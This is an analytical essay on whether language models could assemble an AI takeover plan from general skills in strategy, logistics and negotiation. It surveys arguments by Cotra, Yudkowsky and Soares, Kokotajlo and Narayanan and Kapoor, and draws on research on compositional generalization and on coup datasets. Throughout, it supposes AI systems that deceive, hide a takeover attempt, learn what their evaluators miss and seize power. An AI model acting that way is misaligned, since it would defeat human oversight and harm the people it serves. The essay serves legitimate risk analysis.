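# Can language models assemble a plan for taking power from separately learned strategy, logistics and negotiation?

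## The question and the ideas it depends on

In an AI takeover, an AI system, or several together, gains control over people and institutions, and those people cannot reverse it. None has happened, and writers on AI risk disagree about which of the necessary abilities would appear first. One argument is that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, should learn to deceive long before they learn to take over, if they get good at the things they have read most about. They learn mostly from human writing, which is full of deception in novels, court records, gossip and poker advice. Successful seizures of power are comparatively rare in it.

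The common reply is that a model might be able to plan a takeover without having read about one. It might learn strategy, logistics and negotiation separately, from what generals, shippers and diplomats have written about their work, and combine them into a plan that nobody has written down.

If models learn to deceive well before they can take power, there will be a period in which people discover some of their lies and no model can yet do anything irreversible. But by the time a model could take power, it would be practised at hiding the attempt. If general skills combine easily, this period may be short, and the rarity of a subject in the training text would be a poor guide to when models will master it.

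The argument is fairly well supported where it concerns deception. Roger Dearnaley's essay *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* (2023) points out that models have seen many millions of examples of lying. It describes deceit as a complex behaviour, since a liar has to invent something plausible, preferably model the victim's thoughts, and keep the false story consistent and separate from the true one. A model that becomes deceitful in later training is therefore much more likely to have reused what it learned from people than to have reinvented it. Dearnaley does not apply this to takeover, but the reasoning extends easily, because a model with no examples of a skill to reuse would have to build that skill, which is slower. Deception may also arise in other ways. *AI Deception* (2025) lists imitation of data as one source, along with scoring that favours something the designers did not intend,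 and goals that fit the training examples but not the cases outside them.

### Where a model's abilities come from

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages in training a language model. In the first, pre-training, a neural network (a large set of adjustable numbers) repeatedly predicts what comes next in a very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly after each guess. Developers don't specify which facts or skills the network should learn. It learns whatever improves its predictions, which can include how a railway timetable works or how diplomats phrase a note.

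In post-training, developers adapt a pretrained model for use. Much of this is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may reflect people's preferences or come from an automatic check, such as a program that tests whether a mathematical answer is right.

The prediction stage of training gives detailed feedback on every word, as Dearnaley notes, so it teaches the model closely what the text contains. RL gives much sparser feedback, but it can strengthen behaviour that appears in no text. A model can therefore become good at a task without any written examples, provided that somebody can set the task many times and score the results. Nobody can do this with takeovers, and sceptics of the reply rely heavily on that point.

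Ajeya Cotra gives the fullest statement of the reply in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). Cotra imagines a model that learns first to predict, then to imitate people at a computer, and then, through RL, to do well at tasks as different as mathematics puzzles, strategy games, programming and business advice. Cotra expects such a model to make creative plans in situations very different from any in its training. But Cotra assumes that this kind of training scales up to very powerful systems and argues about what would follow, so the essay was not meant as a test of the reply.

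### Skills, combinations and a library

A *skill* is an ability that a tester can examine separately, such as scheduling transport or working out an opponent's interests. *Composition* is the use of two or more skills or facts together, so that the result of one feeds into or constrains another. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that plans a trip using what it has learned about geography, transport and cuisine. The model has to compose this knowledge if, for instance, the train arrives too late for the restaurant and it must change one of them. Merely listing a museum, a train and a restaurant is not composition, because no choice affects another.

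In a larger, invented case, a national library keeps two million volumes beside a river, and forecasters expect a flood in eight days. One railway leads to high ground. Each train carries 100,000 volumes, so moving the collection takes twenty trains. The transport ministry controls the line and offers two trains a day, which would leave 400,000 volumes behind. Four trains a day would finish the job in five days. The defence ministry owns the only dry depot at the far end and will not lend it without a firm return date. The finance ministry will pay for packing crews only if the move can finish before the flood.

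Most of what the librarian needs is in books. Conservation manuals explain how to pack old volumes and which to rescue first. Railway engineers have written about fitting extra trains onto a busy line, and many books cover bargaining with several parties at once. No book explains how to combine them in this case. The finance ministry is waiting for a workable timetable, which requires the transport ministry to give up two more trains a day. The transport ministry will not clear its line for trains that have nowhere to unload. The depot depends on a return date, which depends on the timetable. One solution is for each ministry to make a conditional promise, worded so that all the promises take effect together.

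Suppose that gets the first trains moving, but still at two a day. The librarian can now use the timetable to work out how long the arguing can continue. After six days, twelve trains will have left, and the remaining eight can just fit into the last two days at four a day. So the transport ministry has to relent by the end of the sixth day, and the volumes the library could best bear to lose should go last, in case it doesn't. The dispute is about whether language models can take steps like this one, which uses arithmetic about trains to set a deadline for a negotiation and an order for the packing.

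*Compositional generalization* is success on combinations that did not occur in training, although their parts did. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026), a paper on robot learning, gives nearly the same definition and credits it to Lake and Baroni (2018). A model would show compositional generalization if it found the six-day limit in the library case after being trained on the manuals and the bargaining advice, but not on any similar case.

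*Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026) represents a task as the set of skills it requires, {x₁, x₂, …, xₖ}, and uses the number of skills, k, as a measure of difficulty. A catalogue of one hundred skills yields 161,700 different sets of three and about 75 million sets of five. Many of these sets are useless, but a body of text can contain worked examples of only a small fraction of them. A plan for taking power would presumably need a large k, where examples are scarcest.

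*Coverage* is the extent to which the training text contains examples of the whole task, not only its parts. The text covers book-packing well but has no examples of the library's predicament. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), a study of image generators, uses the word more narrowly, for the share of possible skill combinations that appears in training. The researchers arranged every combination in a grid, trained models on some cells and tested them on others. The number of distinct combinations in training mattered more than the number of images.

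Politics is very different from pictures, so the result may not carry over. The grid is still useful because it separates two cases that people tend to confuse when they talk about new combinations. In one, a cell is empty but its row and column are both familiar. In the other, the task lies outside the grid, beyond the range of values that training covered. Winning over a few ministries takes ordinary persuasion, but a plan for taking power might need persuasion on a scale that no text records in enough detail to learn from. A model could not get that by recombining familiar parts.

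### Four claims inside the reply

A *power-seeking plan* is an ordered set of steps meant to give the planner lasting control over resources, people or institutions. Anyone who holds that a model could compose one from general skills is making four claims:

1. The knowledge that the plan needs is in the training text.
2. The model has learned that knowledge.
3. The model can combine it for a goal that no text describes.
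4. The result is good enough to work against people who resist.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. Knowledge is missing from the text if the people who have it never wrote it down. For example, a dispatcher may know which depot managers keep their word but never have recorded it. A model can also fail to learn something that is in the text, or learn a subject's vocabulary without the ability to use it.

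A model that fails a task requiring several skills may lack one of those skills rather than the ability to combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained models on basic skills with one-dimensional data and then gave them harder tasks, such as building a KD-tree, a structure that organizes points in several dimensions. The training did not transfer strongly to tasks that also required an operation the models had never learned. This is weak evidence about whether the models can combine skills, because they lacked one of the skills they needed. Conversely, if the full solution to a test problem was in the training text, a model that produces it may only be remembering it.

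The library example is a fair test of the first three claims but not of the last. Its ministries are reluctant, but none of them wants the books to be flooded, and the river does not rise faster in response to a good plan. People who suspected an attempted takeover would look for the plan and change their actions to defeat it, so a plan might combine its parts perfectly and still fail.

All four claims concern *capability*, what a system can do when it tries, rather than *propensity*, what it tends to do unprompted. Bengio and colleagues make this distinction in their account of how people might lose control of AI, and add a third factor, a deployment that gives the system the access and the opportunity. "Power-seeking" usually refers to propensity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the tendency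 of a goal-directed system to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference because these help with almost any goal. A model could be able to write a power-seeking plan without having this tendency, or the reverse.

Uuk and colleagues also show how little of the existing evidence bears directly on the question. They graded 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to loss of control, and judged the risk "weakly plausible", a grade that reflects the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence. The eight properties did not include the ability to draw up a plan for taking power, and Uuk and colleagues did not model how the properties would act together. The studies cover systems only up to mid-2025, so the grades are already dated. The gap in what researchers measure matters more, because Bengio and colleagues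 say a loss of control would require several capabilities used in combination, in sequence and over a long time.

### Writing a plan, having a sound one, and carrying it out

People who ask whether a model can plan may mean whether it can write a plan that looks plausible, write one that would work, or carry one out. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who works on automated planning, complained in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that many papers had confused the first two. They mistook general knowledge about planning for the ability to assemble it into a plan that an executor could follow, with the clashes between subgoals and resources worked out. Kambhampati argued that this mistake is easy to make with things like "wedding plans", which nobody means to execute exactly as written. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) adds that human readers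 tend to give a plausible plan the benefit of the doubt. Both papers found that the models of their day were bad at assembling plans. Those findings are now several generations of models out of date, but readers are still just as inclined to trust a plausible plan.

A memo advising the librarian to secure rail capacity, engage the ministries early and give priority to rare items would leave 400,000 volumes in the water, even though it would read well. Someone has to count the trains to see that. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) ran an equivalent check on nine language models, comparing them with Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, on five formally defined problem domains. It measured the success rate and how far each plan translated into executable actions. Such a check needs a complete statement of the rules, which is more or less possible for the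 railway but not for a finance ministry or a population that has noticed an attempt to rule it.

Carrying out a plan also requires access to the railway line, authority to sign for the depot, and days of sustained work, none of which the plan itself provides. For a language model, much of this depends on the *harness*, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and the ability to call other copies of a model. A sound plan that requires telephoning a ministry will fail if the harness gives the model no way to do so. But an agent that notices a late train and reorders the loading can complete the move even if the plan would have failed as written.

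## The case that combining general knowledge is enough

Few writers have argued at length that a model could plan a takeover from general knowledge. Cotra comes closest. The rest of the case is in a forum thread, online notes to a book and an essay about sixteenth-century conquerors, most of which address a slightly different question. Together, these sources contain four arguments, each with a different weak point.

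### The pieces are already in the text

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned about the dangers of AI, describe a superhuman planner in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *How does the current AI paradigm give rise to the …*, a reader asked where such a planner would come from, since no huge collection of successful real-world strategies exists to train it on. The reader pointed out that a chess program will never produce a plan to hire someone to drug its opponent, because the games it learns from contain no such move.

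One person replied that the training text already contains many plans, "successful and not", with detailed discussion of why people think they worked or failed. The same person argued that any plan a human could think of without first doing groundbreaking experiments is either in the text or implied by it. Another wrote that "the pieces are all there right now", and that chatbots mainly lack ways to act. On this view, the comparison with chess fails because a language model's domain is everything that people have written about.

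The argument assumes that the necessary knowledge is in the training text and that a model can extract what the text only implies. The second assumption is weaker, because the consequences of known facts can be hard to find. Morley's theorem, about the angles of a triangle, follows from geometry that the Greeks knew, but nobody noticed it until 1899.

Yudkowsky and Soares address this difficulty in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the book's website. Their example is Tycho Brahe, an astronomer who spent years in the late 1500s recording the positions of the planets but never found the laws of their motion. A model trained to predict each entry in Brahe's journal would do better the more accurately it could work out where Mars was going, so training would strengthen any part of it that could do this, even though Brahe couldn't. By the same reasoning,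 a model trained to predict what diplomats will say next might learn more about bargaining than the diplomats ever wrote down.

But the example shows only what training would reward, and a model may find another way to get that reward. A footnote on the same page mentions studies in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that learning from people does not in principle prevent a model from surpassing them.

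The first premise has problems too. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023) that much valuable knowledge is in people's heads and private databases rather than public data sets. Lee also expected AI to level off at around human performance on many tasks, a forecast that has already failed in mathematics. His argument about missing knowledge doesn't depend on that forecast, though, and the LessWrong reply partly concedes it by making an exception for plans that need experiments. A model with a suitable harness could ask people for some of what it lacks, but it would have to work out whom to ask, and in a takeover its questions might reveal the plan.

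The thread offers little evidence either way. When the original questioner asked for examples of AI succeeding at real-world goals, the person who had made the strongest claims replied that small ones turn up all the time. The first that came to mind was a personal diet and exercise plan. Such a plan does combine different kinds of knowledge in a limited sense, since what someone eats constrains how they can train, but no one was trying to stop this plan from working.

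### People succeed at things they have never done

People found or run companies, command armies and seize thrones without first practising thousands of times. They often use skills they learned elsewhere, and some succeed at the first attempt. If people can do this, a model with the same general skills should not need many examples either.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo concludes from three extreme cases that a small force can occasionally take over a large region with only a modest advantage in technology and cunning, and with very little information at the start. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, knowing very little about the empire he meant to conquer, and controlled its capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory with 168 soldiers. Afonso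 de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, a small and distant country whose technology was not much better than its enemies'.

Matthew Barnett objected that disease mostly explains the conquests in the Americas. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. Plague played no part in Afonso's success, so disease cannot explain all three cases. Where disease does explain the outcome, the case provides little evidence about anyone's planning.

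A bigger problem for the argument is that Kokotajlo himself attributes the conquerors' cunning to experience of this sort of thing, which the people they attacked lacked. The Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century. Pizarro presumably learned from Cortés, and the Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands. So the men had never done exactly this before, but their societies had practised something close to it.

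The conquerors also had local help. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 local allies, who presumably knew the country and its quarrels far better than he did. A model can consult copies of itself, but they were all trained on the same data, so it would need human advisers or some way to learn as it went. The conquerors learned much of what they knew after they landed, so their success is better evidence that a capable agent can improvise than that anyone could have composed the plan in advance.

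Kokotajlo recognises that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that "perhaps an intelligence advantage would give it the same benefits". The argument depends heavily on this tentative claim, which assumes that extra intelligence can make up for missing experience. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, criticises the underlying habit of placing humans and machines on a single scale of intelligence. If no such scale exists, a model could know far more than Cortés about almost everything and still lack some ordinary ability that every commander has, such as telling when an ally is about to change sides.

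### Broad training produces a general planner

Cotra argues that training a model to predict many kinds of text very accurately pushes it towards principles that help everywhere, such as how causes produce effects and how people think. A model could memorise nearly every sentence it saw if it only had to predict wedding announcements in the *New York Times*, and it could rely on crude statistics if it only had to be roughly right about many kinds of text. When it has to be very accurate about many kinds of text at once, there is too much to memorise and crude statistics are not precise enough. Richard Ngo takes a similar position in a debate with Yudkowsky, published as *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He argues that memorising and general intelligence lie on a continuum, because a system that has to memorise more and more patterns must start to understand them more abstractly. He was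 replying to Yudkowsky's description of GPT-3, an early language model, as a shallow memoriser of patterns.

Reinforcement learning then builds on these principles. Cotra contrasts broad training with that of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which each played a single video game so many times that they arguably memorised long sequences of moves. A model that must do well at hundreds of unrelated, difficult tasks gains more from methods that transfer between them. Its developers will also include tasks meant to teach long-range planning, because they want a system that can do research on its own, and they won't be satisfied until it can plan for goals it has not met before.

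The model also learns about its own situation from the same training. People rate its work, tell it that it is a machine-learning model so that it will be a better assistant, and have it do machine-learning research. Cotra expects it to learn from this, without needing brilliant insight, how its training works and what its evaluators tend to miss. Knowing who controls it and what they would notice would greatly help the model plan to take power, and none of that knowledge comes from accounts of past coups.

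Finally, the ability to plan for open-ended goals is useful for almost any purpose, including ones the developers never intended. Cotra goes on to argue that a model with this ability would probably try to take control, but a model could be able to plan a takeover without being inclined to attempt one.

The weakest premise is that training with human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT) scales up to systems that can advance science by themselves. Cotra labels this premise "HFDT scales far" and calls it plausible, but declines to defend it. The essay also assumes the model's general competence rather than arguing for it.

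Developers also may not get what they want. Suppose a model trained on a thousand varied tasks still plans badly when it has to run a business. Its developers would probably add training tasks that resemble running a business. The model might then become an excellent business planner, but its skill would come from training on similar tasks, and would be little evidence of how well it plans on tasks that nobody adds. Cotra mentions another possibility, from the researcher Eric Drexler, in which planning is spread across many specialised models, none of which plans well alone outside a narrow area.

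### Every step is familiar

A plan can be new as a whole even when every step in it is routine. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their online notes that even a wholly novel insight is "built of mundane parts". In a reply to Seth Herd's *Will LLM agents become the first takeover-capable AGIs?* (2025), Vladimir Nesov suggests that an AI that used tools very reliably might be able to keep improving AI systems by established engineering methods while still unable to come up with important new ideas, and that it might develop that ability later.

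In the library case, the individual steps are familiar. The six-day limit takes only school algebra. If the transport ministry goes from two trains a day to four after *d* days, 2*d* + 4(8 − *d*) trains can leave before the flood, and the books need twenty. Promises that take effect together are also common, and people often rely on them when they buy one house while selling another. A model that could do each of these things might save the library without having read about a similar rescue.

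For that to work, someone has to break the problem into the right steps, the model has to manage each step, and the results have to fit together. Here, carrying out the steps is easier than dividing up the problem and fitting the results together. The librarian has to see that the agreements on trains, the depot and money are one task. If the work is divided by ministry, which is the obvious way to do it, each negotiation gets stuck because the ministries are waiting for one another.

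Well-chosen steps can also conflict. Suppose the conservation manual recommends padded crates for the rarest books, which fill four trains at half the usual load. Those trains carry 200,000 volumes, and the other 1.8 million need eighteen more, so the total rises from twenty to twenty-two. The equation now gives *d* = 5. If the librarian has already told the transport ministry that it can wait until the end of the sixth day, 200,000 volumes will be left behind. The packing advice and the original arithmetic were both sound, but somebody had to notice that following the advice changed the number of trains.

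Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, partly answered this kind of problem in an interview with Lee. When Lee objected that new technology takes years of trial and error, Bostrom replied that a smarter designer could choose a design that tolerates uncertainty, like Lego bricks that click into place without measuring. The librarian could do the same by demanding the extra trains by the end of the fourth day. There would then be room for twenty-four trains, and the crates would no longer matter. But the librarian would have two days less to persuade a reluctant ministry, so the difficulty would move to the negotiation. Harnesses that divide work among copies of a model must also choose the pieces and reconcile them, and experiments with these systems are a more direct test than the argument.

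### What would separate the two views

Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) described systems whose knowledge ranged from middle-school to graduate level, depending on the subject and its distance from their training. This unevenness seems to weaken the case that general knowledge is enough, but it doesn't refute it, because a model that does badly on an unfamiliar task may lack only one of the skills the task requires.

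Success on very hard problems would not settle the question either. In the exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky was willing to believe that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, before the world ended, but he considered designing nanomachinery a different order of problem. Both views are compatible with an AI that proves hard theorems, because proofs can be checked, which lets developers train models on mathematics at enormous scale.

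A better test would use two tasks that need the same skills, one that people have written about extensively and one that they haven't. If combining general knowledge is enough, a model that has mastered the skills should do about equally well on both tasks, and improving at the separate skills should improve its performance on both without new examples of either. If coverage in the training data matters more, the model should do much worse on the second task. Skill-Mix, which asks a model to use several randomly chosen skills in one short text, tests for this kind of combination on a small scale.

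As a safeguard, developers could remove every account of a coup from the training text but keep the books on logistics, strategy and bargaining. If general knowledge is enough, this would barely delay a model's ability to plan a takeover, but the delay could be long if that ability depends more on how well the training text covers coups.

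## The case that it is not enough

Sceptics raise two objections that are easy to confuse. The *distance objection* is that models combine what they know only when the result is close to something in their training. A plan for taking power would be far from anything there, so a model could know every part of it and still be unable to put the parts together. The *feedback objection* applies even if models can combine skills freely. It is that people learn which strategies work by seeing some succeed and others fail, and nobody has enough of those results to teach a model how to take power.

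In the library case, a model might know about railways and about bargaining but miss the six-day limit because it never connects them, which would be a failure of the first kind. Or it might find the limit and write a sensible plan that fails because the transport minister reacts in a way the model lacked the experience to predict. Experiments with artificial puzzles can test the distance objection but are little help with the feedback objection, because puzzles don't react to what the model does.

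### Combinations far from the training data

The distance objection was first raised about small networks. In SCAN, a test by Lake and Baroni, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. *CompoST* (2025) recounts that their networks succeeded only when the test commands closely resembled the training ones. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, were later tested on turning questions into database queries. They did well when the structure of the question was familiar and much worse when it was new.

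Researchers had trained those networks from scratch for one narrow job. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) extended the objection to large models that write out their reasoning, concluding that similarity to the training data matters more than scale. Small models trained under controlled conditions did well on problems like those in their training, but much worse when the task, length or format changed. The leading models of the time showed the same pattern. But developers rarely publish their large models' training data, so outsiders can only estimate how much a test differs from it. The models tested are also more than a year old.

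A network could learn the parts of a task and still fail to combine them. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) suggests a possible mechanism. Networks that had seen the word "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it appeared as the object. The paper hypothesizes that they built separate, reusable representations of a word and its role only for the pairs they had encountered, but leaves open whether this applies to more complex networks.

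### What "near" could mean

Unless someone defines "near" in advance, nothing can refute the distance objection. A sceptic can call every success near and every failure far.

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) defines pattern matching as substitution. For example, a model may have seen that one freight train always delivers the same load as two barges to the same depots. If it then learns what the train delivers to a new depot, it can infer that two barges would deliver the same load there. A new problem is near if a series of such substitutions, each supported by enough examples, turns it into a problem the model has seen. A learner that relies only on these substitutions can solve only near problems.

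Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, look instead at the joins between parts. They separate skills from routing, which determines which later step receives each result. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model can handle a new combination if its training included a compatible example of every join, even if it never included the whole chain. The theorem does not establish that a model must fail where a join is missing. In their experiments with chains of text operations, though, practice at joining mattered a great deal. On unseen four-step chains, a model scored 4.8% before RL, 14.8% after RL on single operations and 42.6% after RL on three-step chains.

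The two definitions can lead to very different conclusions about a takeover. No text contains a plan that a model could turn into a successful takeover by safely swapping a few parts. But strategy, logistics and negotiation constantly interact in military and business history. Histories of July 1914, for example, describe how railway timetables for mobilizing armies limited what diplomats could offer. If it is enough for a model to have seen how these skills combine, the distance objection could be true of language models in general and still give little protection against a takeover.

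Test problems can also look newer than they are. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) re-examined a well-known success by Lake and Baroni, whose network appeared to apply grammar rules in new combinations. If the labels on the words are ignored, 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a combination of operations already present in the 100,000 training episodes. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) found that models answering without written steps scored 70–100% on some new combinations and almost zero on others, even when each combination had only two parts. The models did well when the new combination was equivalent to one from training. For instance, if one operation leaves its input unchanged, applying it before or after another operation gives the same result, so a model that has learned one order has in effect learned both.

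The same problem affects demonstrations with real products. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, replied that simple operating systems are common student projects with public code. Even if the agents did not copy that code, they might have relied on memorized patterns, so the demonstration was weak evidence that they could build something new.

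Comparing a familiar task with an unfamiliar one that needs the same skills is therefore a fair test only if the tester first defines distance and matches the tasks for length and difficulty. If a model then succeeds equally often at both, the distance objection is wrong, at least over the distances tested.

A drop in performance would support the objection only if it persisted when the model organized its work better. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compared models that solve problems recursively with models that write out a chain of thought. The two kinds of model did about equally well on problems like those in training and differed greatly only when the test problems changed. So some failures on unfamiliar problems may come from how a model organizes its work, which a harness can change.

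*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) makes a similar defence of language models. It attributes many failures to combine skills to scarce examples, a poor match with the problem or too little reasoning, and accepts that failures that persist despite plentiful examples would refute this explanation. A sceptic could agree about the scarce examples, which are the subject of the distance objection, and still doubt that more or better reasoning can make up for them.

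### Nobody has scored the strategies

The LessWrong questioner who asked where a superhuman planner would come from was raising the feedback objection, which starts from AI's need for a lot of practice. Language models get this practice from an enormous library of text. Chess programs have no comparable library, but they can learn by playing themselves because a program can recognize checkmate without understanding anything else about the game.

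Strategies for the real world have neither advantage. The questioner defines a real-world goal as one where the possible moves include any action, event or counter-action, not just those on a board. There is no large collection of such strategies with a record of how each turned out. Creating one by trying strategies in the world would be too slow and expensive, and often impossible. Simulating them would require predicting how the world responds to any proposed action, and an AI that could do that would already have the ability in dispute. The questioner concludes that current methods are unlikely to produce a machine that can plan effectively for such goals.

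The step about trials has good support. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to transform society gradually, as electricity did, make a related point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving brought better data, but this took over two decades because mistakes on the road hurt people. They add that societies probably won't permit rapid experiments on people. An AI planning a takeover would experiment without permission, but each trial would risk exposing it.

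The step about simulation is less convincing. Armies learn from war games that leave out most of the world, so a simulator can be useful without being comprehensive. A language model's training text also contains a lot about how ministers and generals behave, so the model can predict some of their behaviour before anyone trains it to plan. But a model that practises against its own simulation of a transport minister may learn to beat only the simulated one. If the simulated minister always gives way on the sixth day, the model will learn to wait until then, and nothing in the simulation will correct it if real ministers behave differently.

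### Power depends on more than planning

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to focusing on intelligence rather than power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but far more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools. An AI could likewise be very capable but have little power if people limited what it could reach.

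In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there are few real-world mental tasks at which AI will far surpass people as it has in chess. They predict that it won't do so at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that much of the error in forecasting comes from chance, and that trained people are already close to the limit. They find existing tests of persuasion unconvincing, some of which only asked people whether they believed something, or to give up a £20 bonus to charity. If they are right, a takeover plan would face uncertainty that more reasoning could not remove.

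The prediction that AI will not meaningfully beat the best people at forecasting is now in doubt. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, written in mid-2026, describes a tournament in which people took the first two places and an AI came third. Alexander judged the best people and the best AI systems too close to tell apart, and expected the systems to be clearly ahead within a year if the trend continued. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, treats the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. A tie does not falsify the forecasting prediction, but a little more progress by the AI systems would.

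The persuasion prediction may be correct and still matter less than it seems, because a planner may need only to find people whose interests already favor doing what the plan requires, and to keep them from seeing what the whole plan would achieve. Cortés's local allies had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. In the library case, every ministry benefits from the conditional promises.

To control AI, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on outside defences than on giving it good values. These defences include audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a limit, and giving each system only the access its task requires. They expect organizations to demand reliable performance on minor tasks before trusting a system with important ones, and they regard deception as an engineering problem. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) disputes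 that such control would be enough without good values. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also excludes military AI, which is a large omission for a question about taking power.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples supports the reply they would presumably reject. An attacker who sends fraudulent emails may have a model search profiles, choose targets and write messages. None of these tasks is malicious alone, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the harm lies in how the attacker combines them. A person combines them in this case, but the example shows that harmless skills can add up to a harmful plan. The dispute is over whether a model could combine them itself.

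In later statements they kept their main position but narrowed it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stressed that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Two months later they joined Kokotajlo and two other forecasters of very rapid progress in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Together they predicted that AI would remain unsuitable through at least 2029 for settings that demand very high reliability.

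*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) points out that an attacker doesn't have to wait while organizations slowly adopt a technology. This point is about people who misuse AI, but an AI acting against its owners would be in much the same position. Safety would then depend mainly on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes AI systems that control people illegitimately, systems that prevent people from building good lives, and systems that leave humanity with no influence over where civilization goes. Bales concludes that the most radical outcomes would require AI to gain enormous power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. A plan could win a lot of money and influence and still fall well short of a takeover.

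### How far the replies go

A good argument against the feedback objection is that a plan does not have to be the best possible. A chess program needs so much practice partly because strong opponents punish small mistakes. But any plan that moves twenty trains in eight days saves the library, however clumsy it is. The argument doesn't establish how good a takeover plan would have to be, though, and the plan would have to be better if the defenders had capable AI too.

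Another reply is that skill can transfer from tasks with scores to tasks without them. Forecasting provides more evidence for this than mathematics does. According to Alexander, the leading AI forecasters are usually general models in a special harness, so much of their ability probably came from training for other things. Their forecasts are judgements about the real world that can be checked against events.

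Even so, a forecaster mostly predicts what will happen without intervening, while a planner has to predict what will happen after a move that nobody has made and that may change how people behave. The distance objection also applies to judgement as well as puzzles, because the scored questions are mostly about elections, wars and other fairly ordinary events in the near future. When two AI forecasters put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI at 1% and 2.2%, Alexander doubted them because the question was so unlike the ones they had been tested on.

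The reply to the distance objection is part argument and part prediction. Readers can confirm that military histories discuss strategy and logistics together. Only tests can show whether seeing such connections is enough for a model to build a long and unfamiliar plan.

### What the two sides disagree about

1. How much does human writing record about seizing power, including what failed and why?
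2. Can models produce combinations that they have never seen, and how quickly do they get worse as the combinations become less familiar?
3. Can models join facts that they learned separately without writing out the steps?
4. Does training on the separate parts teach a model to do the whole task, or does it also need practice at joining them?
5. Does success with short combinations carry over to plans with many dependent steps?
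6. How well do models do when a test requires strategy, negotiation or logistics, especially against opponents who respond?
7. Can a plan be good enough to work if nobody has practised it or checked it against the world?

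## What human writing records about seizing power

Successful seizures of power in single countries are not very rare. Political scientists have counted several hundred coup attempts since the Second World War, and about half succeeded. Nobody has ever seized power over the whole world, so there is no historical account of it for models to read. The argument that models will learn to deceive long before they learn to take over assumes that successful seizures of power are rare in what they read, which fits world takeover better than national coups.

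### How often people have tried

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 coup attempts in 94 states, of which 227 succeeded. Many later researchers started from this list. Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt when soldiers or other members of the state's elite openly and illegally try to remove the chief executive. They count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

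Powell and Thyne admit that the seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet coup of 1991 counts as a failure under it because the coup's leaders deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. They considered judging success by whether the plotters got the government they wanted, but coup leaders nearly always claim to be acting for democracy and freedom, and their real aims are almost impossible to establish.

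The number of coup attempts since 1950 had passed 490 by July 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026). Powell and Thyne then added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions to the whole list.

Other datasets have larger totals. Chin, Carter and Wright (2021), in *The Varieties of Coups D'état*, introduced Colpus, which starts in 1946 and also records who the coup-makers were and what they wanted to change. The regional Colpus figures in Chin and Kirkpatrick (2023), *African coups in the COVID-19 era*, add up to 593 attempts by the end of 2022. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed ones between 1945 and early 2026, along with 281 conspiracies.

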